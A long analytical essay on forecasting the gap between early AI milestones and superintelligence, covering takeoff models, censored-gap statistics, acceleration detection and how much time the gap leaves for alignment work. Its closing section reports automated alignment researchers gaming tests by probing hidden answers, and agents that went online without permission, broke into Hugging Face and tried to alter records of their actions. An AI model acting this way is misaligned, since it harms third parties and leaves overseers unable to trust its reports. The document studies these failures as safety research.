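The top figure matches Davidson's own estimate. He also warns that if training takes fewer than 10²⁸ operations, developers may not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. The table probably exaggerates the contrast, because an AI that takes less compute to train may also take less to run.

More copies of the AI help only if nothing else limits the research. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If that's right, a world with larger training runs also needs larger experiments, so the extra chips don't allow more experiments.

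Developers would also use their spare chips before human-level AI arrived. They could let a weaker AI think for longer, for instance by having it write many answers and choose the best. Davidson thinks this could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and in his model it brings full automation forward by about five years. Some of the spare chips would therefore already be in use when human-level AI arrived, leaving fewer to speed up later progress.

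### When only the first milestone is easy

The first milestone may come early because it was easy compared with the next one, rather than because of anything general about AI. In that case, the gap should be longer.

In Davidson's model, an earlier first milestone can mean a longer gap. This happens when the computation needed for full automation stays fixed and only the distance between the milestones changes. Making takeoff two years shorter then delays full automation by three years, because AI capable enough to help with research arrives later. The first milestone, the 20% mark, therefore comes about five years later. Conversely, if a greater distance between the milestones brings the 20% mark five years earlier, the gap is two years longer.

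Coding could be a milestone of this kind. AI can practise writing programs and check automatically whether they work, so it might replace a company's programmers while still being bad at deciding what to research.

A change of definition can have the same effect. In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced the length of coding task he thought an Automated Coder (AC) had to handle. A lower requirement alone moves the AC forecast earlier without making later milestones easier to reach. But he lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and the model's performance may also be a sign that AI is improving quickly in general. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, the medians for AC and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) moved earlier by similar amounts. If the forecasters had attributed all the new evidence to a strong shared cause, the TED-AI median should have moved further than the AC median.

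### What the models give

Davidson ran his simulation with two distributions for the computation needed for full automation, whose medians were about 10³⁶ and 10³¹ operations. He also gave his own probabilities for each case. All the figures for the gap assume full automation by 2100.

| | Median of 10³⁶ operations | Median of 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: median date of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
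| Simulation: median gap, all cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Simulation: median gap, AI research tasks | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Davidson: chance of a gap under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Davidson: chance of a gap under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Davidson: chance of a gap under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The lower requirement brings full automation forward by nearly ten years and shortens the median gap by 1.2 years. That is only about six weeks for each year full automation moves forward, but it is two-fifths of the gap. Davidson finds it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless full automation needs at least 10³⁸ operations, so very long gaps in his model occur mostly when AI develops late.

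The effect is much weaker for AI research tasks, where the median gap falls by only 14%. The fastest takeoffs don't get any faster. The 10th-percentile gap for research tasks is 1.6 years in the original simulation and 1.7 years with the lower requirement. A shortage of computing power to run AI copies may be part of the reason. An earlier first milestone is therefore probably less closely linked to a shorter gap between automating part of AI research and automating all of it than the headline figures suggest.

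Davidson also assumed some of the link when he set the simulation's inputs. Within each set of runs, he correlated high requirements for full automation with long distances between the milestones, and low requirements with fast growth in investment, since spending can multiply more easily from a low base. He thinks he probably made these correlations too strong, which would produce too many extreme results.

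In the AI Futures Model, b is the ratio of each doubling time of AI's uplift to the one before. In 17% of all runs, b is below AI 2027's value of about 0.7. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that this share was 35% among runs that reached the superhuman coder (SC) in 2027.

An early SC therefore doubles the chance of a b below 0.7, though nearly two-thirds of the early runs still have a higher one. By Bayes' theorem, runs with a b below 0.7 are about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach SC in 2027. The chance of a low b isn't the probability of a one-year takeoff, because b is only one of the things that affect the gap.

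Part of the difference between 17% and 35% comes from settings that increase AI's help with research both before and after SC. The rest comes from a correlation the forecasters added between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly its research taste improves. Without that correlation, the share for early runs would probably fall between the two figures. The forecasters may well be right to include it, but it means the output isn't independent evidence that the two abilities improve together.

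Even if the first milestone arrives late, progress after it could be fast by today's standards. In METR's simpler model, most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. Its author suspects that growth in computing power and automation will produce extremely powerful AI even without the full coding automation and superhuman research taste that make progress so fast in the AI Futures Model.

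An earlier first milestone probably does go with a shorter gap, at least if it arrives before the mid-2030s. Several plausible mechanisms could cause both, and a shortage of large experiments may limit how much the accumulated chips help. But the evidence consists of two models, whose builders chose some of the correlations.

### What the link does to uncertainty

The link also changes how uncertain the second date is. If A is the date of the first milestone and G is the gap, the second milestone arrives at A + G, and

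Var(A + G) = Var(A) + Var(G) + 2 Cov(A, G).

The variance, Var, is the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance, Cov, is positive when early dates tend to go with short gaps and negative when they tend to go with long ones.

Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2036, and the gap is equally likely to be one, three or five years. The variance is 10.7 for the date and 2.7 for the gap. The last column gives the standard deviation in years, which is the square root of the variance.

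| Early dates go with | Second milestone | Covariance | Variance of second date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gaps | 2029, 2035 or 2041 | +5.3 | 24.0 | 4.9 |
| Any gap equally | Nine combinations, 2029 to 2041 | 0 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Long gaps | 2033, 2035 or 2037 | −5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

In every row, the mean gap is three years and the mean second date is 2035, but the standard deviation of the second date is three times as large in the top row as in the bottom one. The standard deviation of the first date is 3.3 years. In the bottom row, the second date is less uncertain than the first because a late first milestone tends to be followed by a short gap, which partly offsets the delay.

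A forecaster who wrongly assumes that the first milestone's date and the gap are unrelated can underestimate the chance of the most urgent case, an early first milestone followed by a short gap. If early dates go with short gaps, the second milestone has a one-in-three chance of arriving in 2029. Assuming the two are unrelated would put that chance at one in nine.

### Revising the gap along with the date

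Now suppose the forecaster learns that the first milestone will arrive in 2028. The expected gap falls to one year if early dates go with short gaps, stays at three if there is no link, and rises to five if early dates go with long gaps. When the relation is roughly a straight line, the rule is

new expected gap = old mean gap + [Cov(A, G) / Var(A)] × (new date − old mean date).

In the top row of the table, the first milestone arrives four years earlier than its mean date. The ratio in square brackets is 0.5, so the gap shrinks by two years. The comparison between Davidson's two simulations implies a much weaker link, in which arriving four years earlier would shorten the median gap by only about six months.

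A forecaster with a simulation can give more weight to the runs that fit the new date, as Halstead did, because each run keeps its own gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the AI Futures Model's runs reach SC in 2027. If b is below 0.7 in 35% of those runs and in 17% of all runs, it must be below 0.7 in 15% of the later runs. If new evidence then raises the chance of SC in 2027 to 50%, the overall share rises from 17% to 25%. A forecaster who moved only the date would leave it at 17%.

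The size of the revision should depend on why the date moved. Evidence that AI is improving at many kinds of research work is a good reason to shorten the gap. If AI has become better only at coding, the reason to shorten the gap is much weaker, and there could even be reason to lengthen it.

The link also determines when a plan is most likely to fail. Suppose a plan needs a gap of at least two years. The average gap is three years, but in every row of the table the plan has a one in three chance of failing. If early dates go with short gaps, it fails when the first milestone arrives in 2028, when people have had the least time to prepare. If early dates go with long gaps, it fails only when the first milestone arrives in 2036, when people have had eight more years to find another plan.

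## What have gaps already observed shown, and how should a forecast change once the first milestone has passed?

None of the gaps between AC, SAR, TED-AI and ASI has closed yet. Gaps between narrower milestones in games, mathematics and research have closed, and forecasters can use them to check how long such gaps last and how well people predict them.

### How long did earlier gaps last?

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, became the first to beat a person in a chess tournament. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The gap is only 14 years if counted from 1983, when the program Belle earned a master's rating. In Go, the program Zen reached a strong amateur rank on an online server in 2011, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, five years later.

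| Field | First milestone | Second milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Win against a person in a tournament, 1967 | Match win against the world champion, 1997 | 30 years |
| Chess | Master's rating, 1983 | Match win against the world champion, 1997 | 14 years |
| Go | Strong amateur rank, 2011 | Match win against a top professional, 2016 | 5 years |
| Reproducing published research | About 20% on a benchmark | Nearly all of the benchmark | 15 months |
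| Mathematics | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Mathematics | The same | Riemann hypothesis proof, November 2026 | 16 months |

The research figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in the Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI's AI found the Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, described it as apparently settled. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind the proof-checking language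 Lean certified it the next day.

The gaps seem to have shrunk from decades to months, but the rows don't cover equal advances in capability. The mathematical milestones also form a neat sequence only in hindsight. If someone in July 2025 had chosen "solve every Millennium Prize problem" as the second milestone, it would still not have been reached.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give more data because they have repeatedly caught up with the best closed models. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open-weight models were four months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the lag at about three months in early December.

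### Did anyone predict these gaps?

People have made few forecasts that name both ends of a gap. The table includes some that come close.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: time until a computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years |
| Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, 1997: time from Deep Blue's win until a computer beats people at Go | 100 years or more | 19 years |
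| Rémi Coulom, a Go programmer, 2014: time from beating a top professional with a four-stone head start to beating one without | 10 years | 2 years |
| AI 2027, April 2025: how far Chinese models would trail the best American ones in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |

Progress took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, but no more than a fifth as long as Hut and Coulom expected. Coulom made this error even though he had written one of the best Go programs of the time. These forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong, so they probably exaggerate how badly people forecast gaps.

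The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast of the Chinese lag as basically right. That gap was easier to predict than the others because it closes with each generation of models, so forecasters could learn from earlier rounds.

A forecast's score can depend on how broadly the grader reads it. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks down Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for predicting that the most advanced AI would stay proprietary. The grader concedes that this is still true of the very best models, but judges a broader version of the claim because Aschenbrenner's policy conclusions depended on it.

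### The gaps missing from the list

A table of closed gaps leaves out every gap that is still open. For example, cars drove themselves around a mock city in a 2007 race run by the US military, but no AI can yet drive everywhere a person can, so that gap is still open after 19 years. The omission matters most for recent gaps, because one that began in early 2025 can appear in the table only if it lasted less than two years.

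Statisticians call an open gap censored, which means they know only its minimum length. Suppose that in each of four years AI reaches the first milestone in two more fields, and that the gap lasts two years in one field of each pair and eight years in the other. A forecaster makes a list in January 2027.

| First milestone reached in January | Field with short gaps | Field with long gaps |
|---|---|---|
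| 2015 | Closed after 2 years | Closed after 8 years |
| 2018 | Closed after 2 years | Closed after 8 years |
| 2021 | Closed after 2 years | Open after 6 years |
| 2024 | Closed after 2 years | Open after 3 years |

The true average is five years, but the six closed gaps average four. Every closed gap that began in 2021 or later lasted two years, so a forecaster could easily conclude that progress has sped up, although the pace has not changed.

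Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. A common solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each case for as long as anyone has watched it. The chance that a gap lasts longer than t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

with one factor for each length, up to t, at which any gap closed. Here d is the number of gaps that closed at that length, and n is the number still open and under observation just before it. At two years, four of the eight gaps closed, so S falls to 50%. The two open gaps leave the count after three and six years. At eight years, both of the remaining gaps closed, so S falls to zero. The method therefore finds that half of the gaps last two years and half last eight, which is correct.

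The Kaplan–Meier method can fail when one gap follows another in the same field. Suppose AI reaches a first milestone in two fields in 2010. In the fast field, the next two gaps last three years each. In the slow field they last 15 years each, so the second gap starts in 2025 and a forecaster in 2027 has observed only two years of it. The fast field's second gap is then the only one observed for three years, and it closed at that point, so the method estimates that every second gap closes within three years. The estimate is wrong because it relies on the assumption that gaps no longer under observation close at the same rate as those still observed.

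The fields where forecasters can already observe several gaps in a row are mostly the ones where AI improved quickly. This is a problem if they use mathematics or coding to predict what will happen in medicine or robotics.

### When does the clock start?

Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of September 2027 for weak AGI, which the site had not yet counted as reached. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, arguing that AI had met three of the question's four tests. He credited GPT-3 with passing a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, GPT-4 with passing a college admissions exam, and GPT-4.5 with passing a weak version of the Turing test, in which an AI has to pass for a person in conversation, which left only a classic Atari game. But Metaculus requires a single system to pass all four tests, so passes by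 three different models don't count.

The recorded start of this gap therefore depends partly on when someone tests a leading model on an old video game. If a model could have passed a year before anyone tried, the recorded gap to superintelligence will be a year too short.

The forecast's lower quartile was 23 September 2026. A forecaster who accepts that no system had qualified by then should remove that quarter of the probability and rescale the rest. The new median is the old 62.5% quantile, which falls in 2028. The median moves later because time has passed without a qualifying system, and this alone gives no reason to change the forecast of the gap.

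Some people who use other definitions say the first milestone has already passed. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* announced that OpenAI's Astra model met a definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. Forrester calls this the first of four stages, so its "AGI" is far from TED-AI.

Even experts with inside access sometimes disagree about whether AI has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

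### Milestones out of order

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while the AI Futures Project still placed AC in the future. Many people would have expected AI to replace ordinary programmers first. In the same month as the proof, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

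The AI Futures Project's definitions don't allow SAR to arrive before AC. But nothing fixes the order of mathematics and coding, so a forecast of the gap between them should allow for negative values. A forecaster who assumes a fixed order may still be waiting for one milestone after the other has passed.

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. On this view, forecasters shouldn't measure the gap to superintelligence from the Riemann proof. The proof is good evidence that AI can improve very quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers, but weaker evidence about other fields.

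### Is progress speeding up in 2026?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, forecasters have some evidence about the gap before it begins. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published signs of such a speedup.

At Anthropic, AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. If the share keeps growing by five percentage points a month, it will reach 100% in November 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points, it will reach 90% in January 2027. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

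OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, the company's coding agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time doesn't measure useful work, though, and over the previous six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

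OpenAI has also set target dates for two milestones, so people will be able to score the gap between them. The first goal, set for September 2026, was an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By its own measurements, OpenAI met that goal. The next is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after the first target date.

Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu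 may have been describing newer models, or people at the lab may disagree about what counts as a speed-up.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace is the most thorough, but it depends on which models and tests METR includes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also thought that other causes probably mattered more than AI's help in late 2025.

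A July note from METR (2026) included a guess that AI might double the overall pace of Anthropic's research "in the next year or so". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. In November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at 1.7 times, an estimate that may have come sooner than some people at METR expected. These estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, so they can't show how much the pace changed between the summer and November.

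### Why acceleration is hard to read

The estimated speedup in progress can depend heavily on where the trend is assumed to change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. If the trend changes at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6, progress speeds up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. One unusually good model, Mythos Preview, accounts for most of the difference, and the second estimate is based on only two months of progress.

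A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold.

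Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI gave researchers much less help than it does now. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method like the one behind these models can raise the pace once, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it.

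Tests are also becoming less informative as AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Events at 70 to 90% of AI 2027's pace

The AI Futures Project compares events with its own scenario, AI 2027. In August 2026 it found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of that pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

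Some of the apparent delay arises because the forecasters, since publishing the scenario, have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping with research when the scenario began. This lower starting point puts AI's help further behind schedule even if it has grown as fast as expected. They also concluded that their predictions for early 2026 fitted events well but those for mid-2026 did not, because China hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

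Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's later assessment as showing that events are several months ahead of AI 2027. This judgement and the AI Futures Project's can both be reasonable, because the project averaged many kinds of progress since April 2025, including public attention to AI, while Mowshowitz looked at how much one company's research had accelerated by October 2026.

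If AI 2027's gap of about one year from SC to ASI lengthened in the same proportion, it would last 13 to 17 months. But the pace before coding automation may be weak evidence of the pace afterwards.

### Waiting after the first milestone

Suppose Metaculus declares weak AGI reached and a year passes without superintelligence. For a long-tailed forecast, it is usually wrong to subtract that year from the expected gap.

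The latest Metaculus forecast has a median gap of 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months. A lognormal distribution fits these figures fairly well, and the table shows what it implies.

| Months since weak AGI without superintelligence | Median months still to go |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 |
| 12 | 53 |
| 24 | 71 |

The expected remaining wait gets longer because the forecast allows for both fast and slow takeoffs. A year without superintelligence rules out the fastest takeoffs, so the slow ones become more likely. After two years without it, the forecaster should expect superintelligence nearly eight years after weak AGI instead of a little over two.

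This calculation uses only the fact that superintelligence hasn't arrived. A forecaster would also see what AI did during the year. If AI had taken over most AI research and each new model came sooner than the last, that would be evidence for a fast world, and it could outweigh the evidence from a year passing without superintelligence.

### Does the forecast sharpen as the end approaches?

Li and colleagues study a case in which forecasters already know how strong the feedback is. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random times. Each one multiplies the software's quality by the same factor and shortens the average wait for the next. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' values for the feedback law, under which each doubling of quality cuts the average wait to 76% of its previous length. They call the moment when quality becomes infinite the explosion.

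The date of the explosion is uncertain because each wait can turn out longer or shorter than average. If q is the ratio of each average wait to the one before, the standard deviation divided by the mean is

relative spread = √((1 − q) / (1 + q)).

When each improvement doubles quality, q is 0.76 and the relative spread is 37%. Smaller improvements make the date more predictable, because there are more of them and their random delays average out.

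| Size of each improvement | Average time to the explosion | Relative spread | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 4% | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 14% | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 37% | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 65% | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

As the explosion gets closer, the forecast becomes more precise in months, but its standard deviation stays the same fraction of the average time left. This is because the process starts again after each improvement, with every average wait reduced by the same factor. If each improvement is a doubling, the average time left at the start is 19 months, with a standard deviation of 7 months. After four doublings, the average is 6.4 months and the standard deviation is 2.4 months, still 37% of the average.

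Between improvements, the expected time left stays the same, so the forecast date moves one day later with each day that passes. When an improvement arrives, the date jumps earlier. Forecasters who keep moving their dates back and forth may therefore be reasoning correctly.

For a finite target such as superintelligence, the relative spread grows as the target gets closer. In the same model, the spread is 40% when nine doublings remain and 59% when three remain. It reaches 100% when one remains, because the forecaster is then waiting for a single random event.

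Forecasters don't know the strength of the feedback, which adds another kind of uncertainty. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that has a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 and a 74% chance of r being above 1, in which case an explosion is certain in the model. The median wait in those cases is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it exceeds five years. The mean is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. Forecasters can reduce their uncertainty about r by watching how quickly progress accelerates, but they can't reduce the uncertainty from the randomness of future improvements this way.

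The model makes the strong assumptions that improvements never fail or make AI worse, that the feedback stays equally strong, and that computing power plays no separate part. Li and colleagues present their dates as illustrations, not forecasts. They prove that the explosion never happens if every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AIs doing the research, which fits Ord's argument about generation times.

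### How many improvements would reveal an acceleration?

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. They make the task easy by assuming that the observer sees every improvement, knows how often improvements arrived at the start, and knows exactly how much the pace would rise if it were accelerating. The observer must then choose between the two possibilities with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

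| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When the observer can first recognise the explosion, more than half of the time is left if progress consists of many small steps, but less than a tenth if each step is a doubling.

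The first few waits reveal almost nothing, because steady and accelerating progress look nearly the same at the start. Later waits differ more, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. For small improvements, the number needed is about

3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ln(1/q).

Making ℓ ten times smaller therefore requires only about 4.6 times as many improvements. Small improvements also arrive much more often, so the observer can decide sooner.

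Nobody outside an AI company has such a clean record. An observer who doesn't know the starting pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the size of the possible acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a slight enough acceleration can't be distinguished from noise.

It is also unclear what counts as one improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. An observer could count 719 ideas, about 372 if each group counts once, or far fewer if only those that affected later research count. Someone who counts only major model releases will be closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

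A trend that has accelerated may not keep accelerating. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The acceleration in their data was real, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their forecast.

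## How much time does the gap leave for alignment work?

Until AI reaches the first milestone, people do most of the work on alignment. During the gap, AI may be able to do much of it. Alignment researchers can therefore use a forecast of the first milestone's date to estimate how long they will have to rely mainly on themselves, and a forecast of the gap to estimate how long they will have AI's help before superintelligence arrives.

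If superintelligence is four years away, the Automated Coder (AC) could arrive in one year, leaving a three-year gap, or in three years, leaving a one-year gap. In the first case, researchers have little time to prepare but three years to study powerful AI. In the second, they have plenty of time to prepare but only one year to do all their work on the most capable systems.

Some work has to start before the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so they would come too late if governments waited for dangerous abilities to arrive. Theory also needs an early start, because AI will probably speed it up less than work with a clear measure of success. Tests of nearly superintelligent AI have to wait for the gap, because that AI won't exist until then.

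### Turning months into work

Suppose an alignment programme would take people five years, and AI can't speed up one fifth of it, perhaps because some tests have to run for a fixed time. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, the programme takes

1 + 4/10 = 1.4 years.

This would only just fit into the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate for nine doublings of software quality. By Amdahl's law, the programme will always take at least a year, so it can't fit into a nine-month gap however much AI helps.

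The table shows how many months the programme takes with different amounts of help.

| Speed-up of the rest | AI can't help with a fifth | AI can't help with a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 36 | 31.5 |
| Tenfold | 17 | 8.7 |
| Hundredfold | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 12 | 3 |

If AI speeds up most alignment work tenfold, reducing the share it doesn't speed up from a fifth to a twentieth saves about eight months. Keeping that share at a fifth and raising the speedup to a hundredfold saves only about four months.

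Which part people do before the gap also matters. Finishing all four years of the work that AI could speed up would still leave the year-long slow part, which wouldn't fit in a nine-month gap. Finishing eight months of the slow part instead would leave four months of it, plus 4.8 months for everything else with tenfold help, and the total of 8.8 months would fit. But some of the slow part may be tests of AI that doesn't exist until the gap begins. A plan that needs eleven months of such tests can't be finished in a nine-month gap, however well people prepare.

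### If AI helps capability research more

AI also speeds up the capability research that ends the gap. Suppose this research would take ten years at the human pace.

| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of alignment research | Length of gap | Alignment work done, at the human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 20 | 20 | 6 months | 10 years |
| 20 | 5 | 6 months | 2.5 years |

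Halving the gap doesn't reduce how much alignment work gets done if AI speeds up that work as much as capability research, but it halves the time available for work that AI can't speed up. If AI speeds up capability research four times as much as alignment research, alignment researchers get a quarter as much done before superintelligence arrives as they would if both sped up equally.

There is good reason to expect AI to help capability research more than alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains that capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can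 infer from the results about the AI they care about.

Spending more on alignment may not make up the difference. In one of their models, Li and colleagues assign a fixed share of AI researchers to improving oversight, meaning people's ability to monitor and control AI. Changing that share changes how much oversight has improved by a given date. But except in a borderline case, it doesn't change whether oversight or capability pulls ahead in the long run. The long-run outcome depends on how much extra researchers help in each field and how quickly each field gets harder. Li and colleagues therefore want the returns to oversight research measured as well as its budget. Ho and Whitfill estimate returns for three areas of AI, none of which is alignment.

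### What AI can already do

Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the first strong evidence that AI can do alignment research in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. They had AI work on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

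Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

The 0.97 somewhat overstates the methods' success, because the AIs could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so could fit their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another promising one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly. Even so, the success on small models is better evidence that AI can search for methods quickly than that the methods will work on the AI that exists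 during the gap.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried ten more practical problems, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain small models, tested each in about half an hour, and built on the results. Its best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the problem. Claude took six hours on average to beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers. It cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

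The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing its score, while the AI tried between 44 and 221 methods for each problem. Still, alignment work would need this kind of quick trial and error if the gap were short.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, describes the experiment most like the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The result is impressive, although the early version had already received some alignment training and the score covers only the ten known problems.

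Sixty hours would fit easily into almost any gap. But some failures may appear only after an AI has been working by itself for days. In nine months, one computer running tests back to back could finish about 13,000 half-hour tests but only 90 three-day tests. More computers would help, except where each test depends on the result of the last. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

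AI also needs something to measure when it does alignment work. Some dangerous failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. People can build many of these evaluations before the gap begins, and each one gives AI more to do during it.

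### Trusting the automated researchers

Wen and colleagues' AIs also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One AI worked out hidden test answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these, the AI reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. That is reassuring about today's AI, but Chen and colleagues note that their AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

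Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. If agents like these did alignment research, people would have to wonder whether they had reported their results honestly.

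Bowkis and colleagues argue that using each generation of AI to help show that the next is safe could fail even if no AI is hiding anything. Someone has to combine all the evidence into one estimate of the risk, and there is no known correct answer to check that estimate against. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned AI. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but if they share the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten. AIs that do this research and were trained the same way are likely to share many blind spots.

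The chance of an error grows with each generation in the chain. If the gap contains five generations and each generation's safety estimate has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 77%, assuming independent errors.

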